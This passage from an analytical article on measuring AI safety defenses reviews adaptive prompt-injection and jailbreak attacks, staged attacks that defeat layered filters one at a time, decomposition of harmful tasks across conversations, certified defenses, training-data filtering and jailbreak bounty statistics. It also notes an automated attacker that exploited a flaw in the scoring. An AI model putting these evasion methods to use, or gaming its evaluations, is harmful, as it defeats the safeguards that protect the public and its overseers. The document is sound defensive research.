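| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |

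The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it is about as high as with no defense. MELON's 95% is for an attacker who knows how the defense works. Without that knowledge, the search still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have provided limited protection.

The results also depended on the model behind the defense. The table mostly uses the models that Nasr and colleagues highlight, but GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defense, and between 47% and 81% with one, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken it too, though they didn't test this.

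Even the static tests suggested that Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell instructions from data, was a weak defense. Static attacks succeeded only 1% of the time against one model with Spotlighting, but much of that resistance came from the model's own training against prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the rate was still only 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate from 30% to 28%, and the search then succeeded 99% of the time.

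#### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the automated search with the human competitors on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search broke 20 of them (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario. The competitors, counted as one group, broke all 29.

People did better than the search largely because many of them worked on each scenario and one success was enough, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

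The competition also shows how uninformative an average can be. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of human submissions succeeded, depending on the model, and a tester who looked only at those rates might have called the defense strong. Yet the competitors produced 69 working attacks on it. (The rate per submission is a rough measure in any case, since the prizes encouraged people to go on shortening prompts that already worked.)

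#### How far the result reaches

This study tested only two of the twelve defenses against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection. The jailbreaks almost always succeeded against both RPO and Circuit Breakers, but two is a small sample for concluding that jailbreak defenses in general will fail.

The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense and used different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, so the results don't show what a typical attacker could do. They also left out defenses that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks. Leaving them out was reasonable for a study of how to run evaluations, but it means that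 the twelve defenses tested, all of which broke, were ones the researchers had some hope of breaking.

Within these limits, the zero-failure formula can also give a lower bound on the chance that a new defense breaks. If all twelve defenses broke, and the next one is like another draw from the same pool, the 95% lower bound is $0.05^{1/12}\approx 78\%$. A developer who publishes a new defense of one of these four kinds with only static results should expect readers to start from roughly that figure.

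### A test of layered filters

Layers of defense are attractive because an attack has to get past all of them. If the layers' mistakes are unrelated, their miss rates multiply, so an input filter that misses 5% of attacks and an output filter that misses 10% would together miss only 0.5%. An attacker guessing blindly would need about 200 attempts on average to get past both.

If an attacker can work on one layer at a time, the numbers of attempts needed for each layer add instead of multiplying. Getting past the input filter alone would take about 20 attempts and the output filter alone about 10, so getting past both would take about 30 attempts instead of 200, provided the attacker can combine the two solutions.

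In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. Companies don't publish their filters, so the researchers built their own system, with the open model Qwen3-14B between an input filter and an output filter. They set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept, which favored the defense. The forbidden requests were ones no innocent user would have reason to make.

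An existing attack that rewords requests to make them more persuasive failed on every request, even with 40 attempts at each. A staged attack that targeted the layers separately succeeded on 71% of the requests. When the researchers developed the staged attack on a stand-in system with different filters and then used it on the target, it succeeded on 33%.

Both figures are best-case results. The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. For the 33%, the researchers chose among candidates by testing them on the target's individual filters, which an outsider may be unable to do. An attacker with only one version, or no way to run those tests, would probably do worse.

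Combining the solutions also weakened the attack. On the model without filters, the staged attack did worse than the ordinary rewording attack because the parts meant to get past the filters interfered with the request. So the layers gave some protection even against an attack designed to defeat them.

The main attack relied on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike and take the same time, whichever part of the system produced them. In the example above, this change would raise the number of attempts an attacker needs from 30 toward 200. It wouldn't stop an attack developed on a stand-in, so the researchers also suggest making the filters as different as possible from anything attackers can download.

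### Is a broken defense useless?

A defense broken by an adaptive attack can still help against most kinds of misuse, because few people who misuse a chatbot search for weaknesses in its defenses. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defense, since filters block some unsophisticated attacks. McKenzie and colleagues' filters stopped every request in the ordinary test, although the staged attack later got through.

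Suppose that of every 100 attempts to misuse a model, 95 use copied prompts and five come from people who have searched for a weakness. A filter cuts the success rate of copied prompts from 20% to 0.5%, but the searchers succeed 90% of the time with or without it. The filter therefore reduces total successes from 23.5 to about 5, though an adaptive test alone would have shown no benefit. Nine-tenths of the remaining successes come from the searchers.

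How much the reduction matters depends on the harm. Each attack the filter stops spares a victim when the misuse is harassment or petty fraud. But if attackers want help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the five attacks that still succeed may matter more than the 18 or so that the filter stopped.

The benefit also depends on searchers not sharing their methods. If one of them posts a working prompt, the people who copy prompts can use it even if they lack the skill to find one, and their success rate rises from 0.5% toward 90% until the developer blocks the prompt.

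Some filters also reduce the success of persistent attackers. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards did not make the system secure, since an attacker who made 200 attempts was still more likely to succeed than fail.

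A filter can also make a model less useful. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. For many customers, that loss would be a worse problem than prompt injection.

### What surviving a search shows

A successful adaptive attack proves that the defense can be broken. How much we can learn from a failed attack depends on who was searching. Nasr and colleagues are right that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", but a failed attack can still be good evidence that the defense holds, as the earlier calculation for red-team campaigns showed.

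People broke all 29 shared scenarios, but the automated search missed nine of them, which suggests that a single run of that search has roughly a 31% chance of missing a weakness that exists. Someone who initially thinks a new defense is 90% likely to be breakable is giving odds of 9 to 1. If the search finds no weakness, those odds should fall to about 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%, so they should still expect the defense to break.

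A defense's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which attacker searches for weaknesses. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 lost 14.3% of the time when another copy of Opus attacked it and 2.9% of the time when GPT-5.4 attacked it. A developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have reported a rate about one-fifth as high as one who tested with Opus.

Even the strongest attacker can miss weaknesses that a weaker one finds. Opus won the most battles overall as an attacker and GPT-5.4 the fewest. But in a scenario where the attacker tries to get a free item from a merchant in a game, Opus won none of its 15 battles and GPT-5.4 won eight. In a later experiment on the same scenario, Opus won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini, after winning none of five earlier. A strong attacker can therefore miss a weakness it is able to exploit, so it is useful to repeat searches as well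 as vary them.

An attack's success also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 prompt injection attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. In the graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model with extended reasoning.

More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, this result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% for the same attacker in similar scenarios. Opus 5 also improved in Gray Swan's more general test, but attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

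#### Automated searchers

Automated attackers make it practical to run the same search many times, including on systems already known to be weak. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to their agents' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main documents. In the paper-review scenario, Opus beat Gemini in 13 of 15 battles without the paragraph and in none of 15 with it. The first result is a positive control. It shows that Opus could break the undefended system, so its 15 failures are much stronger evidence for the defense than failures by an attacker of unknown ability would be. Even so, the upper bound on its chance of winning the next battle is still 18%. In another scenario, where the agent holds a previous user's password, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without the paragraph.

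An automated search for attacks can make a defense look stronger or weaker than it is. Many commercial models refuse to write certain attacks, so a test that uses one as the attacker may be easier to pass than it looks. AI4I avoided this problem by using open models with their refusals removed. A search can also produce attacks that score well without defeating the defense. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers had learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring this way, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

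Better searchers also make old results less reassuring. A defense that survived the best automated attacker of 2025 has survived something that attackers can now improve on, even if the defense hasn't changed. A developer can't tell from old test results how it would do against a new searcher and has to run the search again. (Two kinds of evidence don't go out of date in quite this way: a proof that covers every attack in a defined set, and a record of how much effort a given attacker needed.)

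Results are also hard to compare when the attacker model changes. AI4I attacked Fable 5 with one open model and, some months later, Fable 5.1 with a newer one. The persuasive rewording attack succeeded 18 times as often on the newer Claude model, and AI4I can't say exactly how much of that increase came from the attacker. It doubts that the attacker explains all of it, because child safety attacks using the tree search became less successful, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the two effects, but AI4I hasn't done so.

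## Guarantees that hold for every attack in a defined set

If a developer proves that a defense stops every attack in a set $A$, the proof still holds when attackers improve, whereas old test results can become useless. It doesn't matter which attacks in $A$ people choose or how long they search among them. Only attacks outside $A$ can succeed, so $R_Q\le 1-Q(A)$, where $Q(A)$ is the share of future attacks that belong to the set. The developer has to forecast only that share, not the whole mix of attacks. If the share is 5%, the bound is 95%, which is hardly useful. Attackers can also read the proof and choose something outside the set, so the share will probably fall after publication.

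Researchers call such defenses certified. They had studied them extensively for image classifiers before they tried them on chatbots.

### Erasing what the attacker may have added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which it describes as the first defense of this kind against jailbreaks. The defense was designed for the gibberish that automated search attacks add to a forbidden request. It runs an ordinary filter on the prompt as received, then without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on, removing up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defense blocks the prompt.

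Suppose an attacker adds a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens to a request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$. If the filter recognizes $P$, the defense blocks the prompt whatever the suffix contains. Write $F(P)=1$ if the filter flags $P$, and $E(P)=1$ if the whole procedure does. For requests drawn from any distribution $H$,

$$\mathrm{E}_{P\sim H}\big[E(P+s)\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{E}_{P\sim H}\big[F(P)\big]\qquad\text{for every } |s|\le d.$$

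A tester can therefore certify the defense without running any attacks, by measuring the filter's accuracy on undisguised requests. On AdvBench, that accuracy was 92% when Llama 2 acted as the filter and 100% for a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained. Without the repeated checks, when the small classifier ran only once per prompt, an automated search got every harmful request past it by adding 12 tokens.

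However, the guarantee covers only requests that the filter catches without a disguise. With Llama 2, the filter misses 8% of these. The 100% comes from 120 requests, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%, and the classifier had trained on other requests from the same benchmark. The proof means that the test attacks don't have to resemble future attacks, but the test requests still have to resemble future requests.

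Covering more attacks also takes more computation. This table counts the versions the filter has to check if a prompt is 30 tokens long and the attacker may have added up to six of them:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 4.6 seconds per prompt for up to four scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Checking each additional version could also block a harmless prompt by mistake, although the small classifier still passed 99.2% of harmless prompts at six tokens. A faster variant for suffixes checks a random 30% of the versions. It caught over 90% of attacks in less than 0.03 seconds but has no guarantee.

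Most kinds of jailbreak are outside these sets. A role-play can add hundreds of tokens, and a translation or a persuasive rewording leaves no intact copy of the request to uncover. Kumar and colleagues list attacks that change the request itself as a problem for future work.

### Assuming that attacks are fragile

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from an observation about the same gibberish suffixes, which often stop working if someone changes a few characters. Their defense makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each and sends them all to the model. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy has a chance $c$ of failing as a jailbreak, the chance that the defense stops the attack is

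$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}c^t(1-c)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $c=0.9$, that comes to more than 99.9%. With $c=0.1$, it is 0.2%, so voting makes the defense worse against an attack that usually survives the changes.

To calculate $c$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. They then calculate how often random changes hit that many characters. But this assumption makes it much harder to tell whether an attack belongs to $A$. Anyone can check whether erase-and-check covers an attack by counting the added tokens, but the only way to learn whether a new attack is fragile enough for SmoothLLM's guarantee is to try it. For example, a role-play attack may still work when misspelled if the model copes well with typos.

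The assumption isn't quite true even of the attacks that inspired it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured success against the number of changed characters on two 7-billion-parameter models. Success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. One curve they fitted for Llama 2 was

$$0.165\,e^{-0.1121k}+0.0427,$$

which gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten changes and never falls below 4.3%.

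Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker condition, in which an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. This is more realistic, but the developer has to estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing a particular attack on a particular model, and they acknowledge that the fitted values may not apply to other combinations. The developer still has to rely on a test result and assume that future attacks will behave like the tested ones.

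In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly remove parts of the user's text instead of altering characters, and train the model to handle the gaps. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% under character-level methods. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a method that works even when the defender can't access the model's parameters, and reports that it also works against adaptive attacks.

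These improve on the defenses of 2023. But the guarantee from Cheng and colleagues covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens, and someone who rewords a request may change nearly every token in it.

### Why jailbreaks have no natural boundary

Limits on the size of a change make more sense for images than for text. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 8/255. The altered image looks the same to a person, so everyone agrees the classifier should give it the same label. A classifier clearly has to resist all such changes to be secure, but one that does may still have other weaknesses.

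No agreed measure of distance between texts reliably reflects differences in harm. Changing one word turns "How do I treat poisoning?" into "How do I cause poisoning?", while translating a harmful request into Swahili may change every word and leave it just as harmful. A developer could use a language model to measure distance in meaning, but the guarantee would then depend on the model's measurements, which attackers could try to manipulate.

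Harm is also hard to define. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. And if any prompt that produces harmful text counts as an attack, so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied, even though the user learns nothing from it.

Chatbots may be easier to defend than image classifiers, a possibility Rando and colleagues also discuss. An image classifier has to get every picture right, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain behavior, whatever the context. Erase-and-check uses this difference by blocking a prompt if even one version of it looks suspicious, since hardly anyone would disguise a harmless request as a harmful one. Still, after a decade of research, even the problem of small pixel changes is largely unsolved, so it would be surprising if jailbreaks, a less clearly defined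 problem, turned out to be easy to defend against.

### Proofs that some filters must fail

A developer could instead define $A$ as every prompt that would draw a harmful answer, and look for a filter that recognizes them all. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models no efficient filter can do this.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let a sender lock a message quickly so that nobody else can open it without a set amount of computing time. One version uses the calculation

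$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Somebody who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and adding more processors doesn't help.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the result in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

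Some of the assumptions are realistic. Companies do use filters much smaller than the model, because a second model of the same size would be expensive to run and would also need to be made safe. But Ball and colleagues constructed the model in their proof to unpack hidden messages without being asked, which they accept is contrived. An ordinary model would need instructions to do this, which a filter could look for. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

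A second theorem concerns filters on outputs, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm is hard to recognize, as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, so it doesn't show that a filter must miss plain instructions for a weapon. Neither theorem covers monitors that read the model's internal activations, since both assume that the filter works from outside the model.

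*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had earlier given a simpler argument about outputs. If a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and the filter sees only the reply, then any harmless-looking reply could be an encoded harmful one. The filter must therefore either allow everything or block everything. The paper concedes that this result doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the prompt. Real models also make mistakes when they follow complicated codes, although this is less of an obstacle for attackers when the model can run programs.

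### Harmful help from harmless answers

Even a perfect filter would leave another gap. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out that people can split a harmful task into parts that each have ordinary uses and ask about them in separate conversations. Each answer is harmless by itself, and a filter that reads one conversation at a time can't detect how the user will combine them. The model never gives help it is meant to refuse, so the attack success rate could be zero even though the attackers get what they want.

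How much the parts of a harmful text help an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. In the extreme case, a model that prints the alphabet has supplied every part of every harmful text, but only someone who already knew the text could put the letters together. The argument is therefore strongest when the parts are hard to find and easy to put together.

A later paper measures the information that leaks out. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, consider an attacker whose confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and define the leakage as

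$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% is a leakage of about 1.15. If a defense limits the expected leakage to $\varepsilon$ per answer, $k$ answers provably leak at most $k\varepsilon$, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. To keep the total leakage from 100 independent answers below 1.15, the developer would have to limit each answer to about 0.0115.

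That limit would make a chatbot much less useful. One defense in the paper gives the real answer with probability $\varepsilon$ divided by the largest expected leakage from any single answer, and otherwise returns something like a blank. If that leakage is 0.5, users would get a real answer only 2.3% of the time. Better defenses may exist, but the paper also proves that any defense with such a limit restricts what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden topic. A virologist would lose much more than someone asking about cooking, who might lose nothing.

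In an experiment on biology questions, automated attackers gained about twice as much information by asking harmless-looking questions as by using a standard jailbreak method. The harmless-looking questions also triggered the filter less often. The attackers were small open models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a skilled person would gain.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

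A model can't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned, however the prompt is worded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering the training data by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of those terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The milder filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

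The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the options. (In the original benchmark, always picking the longest option gives a score of 46%.)

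O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models on relevant papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. This test is harsher than any jailbreak, because someone who only writes prompts can't retrain a model. The result is good evidence that most of the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

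For jailbreaks, the set $A$ now consists of every attack that depends on the model's own knowledge of the topic, including attacks in families nobody has invented. But nobody has proved that the defense stops all of them. Filters miss some documents, and a more capable model might work out missing facts from the biology it did learn. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is too weak to show how often that would happen with today's best models.

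The clearest gap appears when the prompt contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. The gap may matter less because anyone who can find the right paper can also read it. It matters more if the model can interpret the paper much better than the attacker can.

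Removing the right data is also difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several obstacles, including cost, filtering mistakes, damage to data quality and the many languages on the internet. For example, a list of English terms won't catch a dangerous document in Russian. The task is easier when the dangerous material is clearly defined. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a biological model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data.

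*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that much of the knowledge people misuse also has good uses, but still considers filtering safer because other safeguards are so unreliable. It adds that a developer could teach the knowledge back to a separate version of the model with fairly few resources. According to *DETER* (2026), filtering individual tokens also becomes more effective as models grow. But the method does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as fraudulent business letters, which a model can write if it can write polite ones.

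### Limiting what a system can do

Developers can also limit the damage by restricting what the system can do, whatever text it reads. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues adapt an old method from computer security, in which every user, model, tool and file has a level of trust. A tool accepts instructions only from a source at least as trusted as the tool, and a model can't take input from a file less trusted than the model.

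Suppose an email assistant uses two models, and only the trusted one can send mail. The less trusted model reads messages from strangers and can only choose from a list of approved summaries, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". Software stores the bracketed details separately, and the trusted model never reads them. If a message contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, the instruction never reaches anything with the authority to follow it. Here $A$ contains every possible message from a stranger, and the developer doesn't need to recognize any of them as an attack. The guarantee covers only unauthorized actions, so a dishonest message could still lead to a false summary.

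This works for prompt injection because the system can trust the user without trusting whoever wrote the message. The harm is also usually an action, such as sending a file or making a payment, which software can block. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose instructions the system is supposed to follow. The harm is in the answer itself, such as an explanation of how to make a weapon, so restricting the model's tools doesn't prevent it.

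A developer would have to restrict the model's answers to get the same kind of guarantee against jailbreaks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues describe a system that can reply only with approved templates, which a developer could check one by one. A bank could limit a customer service assistant to 200 approved replies, and no prompt would get it to explain how to make a weapon. A general chatbot can't work this way, because people use it for answers that nobody has written in advance.

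## Measuring how much effort a defense costs attackers

A developer who can't prove that a general chatbot will resist every attack can still try to show that breaking it takes a lot of work, measured as the minimum hours or dollars an attacker needs to find a jailbreak.

A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes doesn't require predicting the mix of future attacks, which is the hardest part of forecasting a success rate. The tester lets people search for a jailbreak however they like and records how long they take. A success counts even if it uses a method nobody had thought of.

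The claim assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers in skill, tools and motive. This assumption is often easier to defend than one about attacks. A developer can recruit testers who are better than most attackers, and if they find nothing, weaker attackers should need even longer to find a jailbreak. The reasoning fails if attackers have a tool that the testers lacked, or a much stronger reason to keep going.

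### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind. Anthropic put two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one checking the user's prompt and the other the reply as the model wrote it. The researchers trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The company then ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to report weaknesses.

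Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward for a universal jailbreak was up to $15,000.

The researchers used a language model to compare each reply with a list of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. A question counted as answered if the reply scored at least half as many points as that model's average answer. A universal jailbreak had to answer all ten questions, and none of the 113 submitted reports did. Nine reports answered more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined.

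Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs. They counted the blocks of time in which each person was active and adjusted the total using hours that participants reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If people overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

The defense was also too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. So the 4,720 hours apply to a prototype that no company would have released in that form.

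Many of the best reports exploited the grading rather than the defense. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got the model to give very long answers that scored points through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. The researchers didn't count it against the classifiers, which is fair for a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could still exploit a bug elsewhere in the system.

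### What 4,720 hours without a find rules out

The simplest way to use such a result is to suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of searching. The chance of no find in $H$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda H}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the rule of three again, with hours in place of prompts:

$$e^{-\lambda H}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{H}\approx\frac{3}{H}.$$

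For 4,720 hours, the 95% upper limit is about 0.00064 finds per hour, so the result is consistent with up to about six finds in the next 10,000 comparable hours. That limit is about nine finds at the low end of the interval for the hours and about four at the high end. If the report that relied on the bug counts as a find, the limit for 4,720 hours rises from about six to ten.

The same calculation gives a lower limit of $H/3$, or about 1,570 hours, on the average effort per find. A developer who advertises thousands of hours of testing can therefore claim only about a third of that figure as the minimum average effort. Some attackers will succeed sooner. At the highest rate consistent with the bounty, someone who searched for 100 hours would have a 6% chance of success. A group can also share the work, and fifty people working eight hours a day would put in 1,570 hours in about four days.

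Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because hours from the same person aren't independent. None of the 183 participants succeeded, after about 26 hours of effort each. Counting each participant as one trial gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the share of similar people who could break the system with similar effort, so up to 16 of 1,000 such attackers might succeed.

Differences in motive are harder to adjust for. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. Some of the most skilled people may have had better-paid work, and someone who wanted a weapon might continue long after a bounty hunter gave up. But the participants had help that a criminal wouldn't get. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try again.

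### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to spend a week attacking a system protected by constitutional classifiers. This version guarded only against questions about chemical weapons, and participants faced eight questions instead of ten. Anthropic had also developed classifiers that refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 conversations with the system.

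In the first five days, nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did over the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer.

The single find in the demonstration is consistent with the earlier result, because the bounty's upper limit allowed for 2.4 finds in 3,700 hours. If both systems had the same rate, there would be a 44% chance that a single find in the combined 8,420 hours fell in the demonstration, so we can't tell from the totals whether the second system was easier to break. Anyone who had taken the bounty to mean that the defense couldn't be broken was wrong within weeks of the paper's publication.

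The timing of the successes is stronger evidence, and it counts against a constant rate. If each of the four had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would be $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. Participants probably needed several days to work through the questions and learn what the classifiers missed. Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep trying.

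Feedback was also faster than in the bounty. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, so they could correct their approach at once. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

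### When the rate changes

If the rate varies over time, the chance of no find in $H$ hours becomes

$$\exp\left(-\int_0^H \lambda(t)\,dt\right).$$

A search that finds nothing therefore limits only the average rate of finds during the hours already searched. To set a limit for later hours, a developer has to assume that the rate will rise by no more than some factor $k$. The limit of about six finds in 10,000 hours then becomes $6k$, or about 60 if new tools make searchers ten times as fast.

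The rate can also fall, for example if searchers find the easy weaknesses early and the developer fixes them. But tools tend to raise it, as in one example from Anthropic's later tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of the defense, each tested through bounties with a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. The paper classes a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

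| Version of the defense | Red-team queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Activation monitor first, then monitor and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

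Against the third version, participants in the bounty found no single method for getting answers to every question in as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer who relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated how much effort the strongest attackers needed.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier measurements of how much effort people needed to find jailbreaks by hand don't show what the same people could do with such a tool.

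#### Few finds and two kinds of hours

The table contains too few finds to establish the steady progress it seems to show. If the newest and oldest versions were equally easy to break, a comparison at least this favorable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. Improvement is plausible, though, especially because the designers changed the system to address known weaknesses.

The newest version went through 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Under the constant-rate model, that is consistent with up to 17 finds in 10,000 hours, compared with about six for the 2025 prototype. The higher limit doesn't necessarily mean the newer defense is weaker. The limit depends on how long people searched as well as on how good the defense is, and people spent less time attacking the newest version.

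The person who found the one high-risk weakness in the newest version took 30 hours. Including the time of everyone who searched and failed, the find took about 1,736 hours. The smaller figure is closer to the time a capable attacker needs, while the larger one is the total for a group in which nobody knows beforehand who will succeed. A reader who sees only one figure could misjudge the effort by a factor of nearly 60.

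A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, using two jailbreak methods that had gotten past its older classifiers. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. An attacker who isn't an expert might not notice the mistakes.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Automated searches let researchers measure effort in dollars. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models this way, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

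To avoid testing every attack on every request, the researchers worked in stages. For each model and each of five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks), they first tried an attack on eight requests. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72 requests for that subject. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

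| July 2026 results | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |
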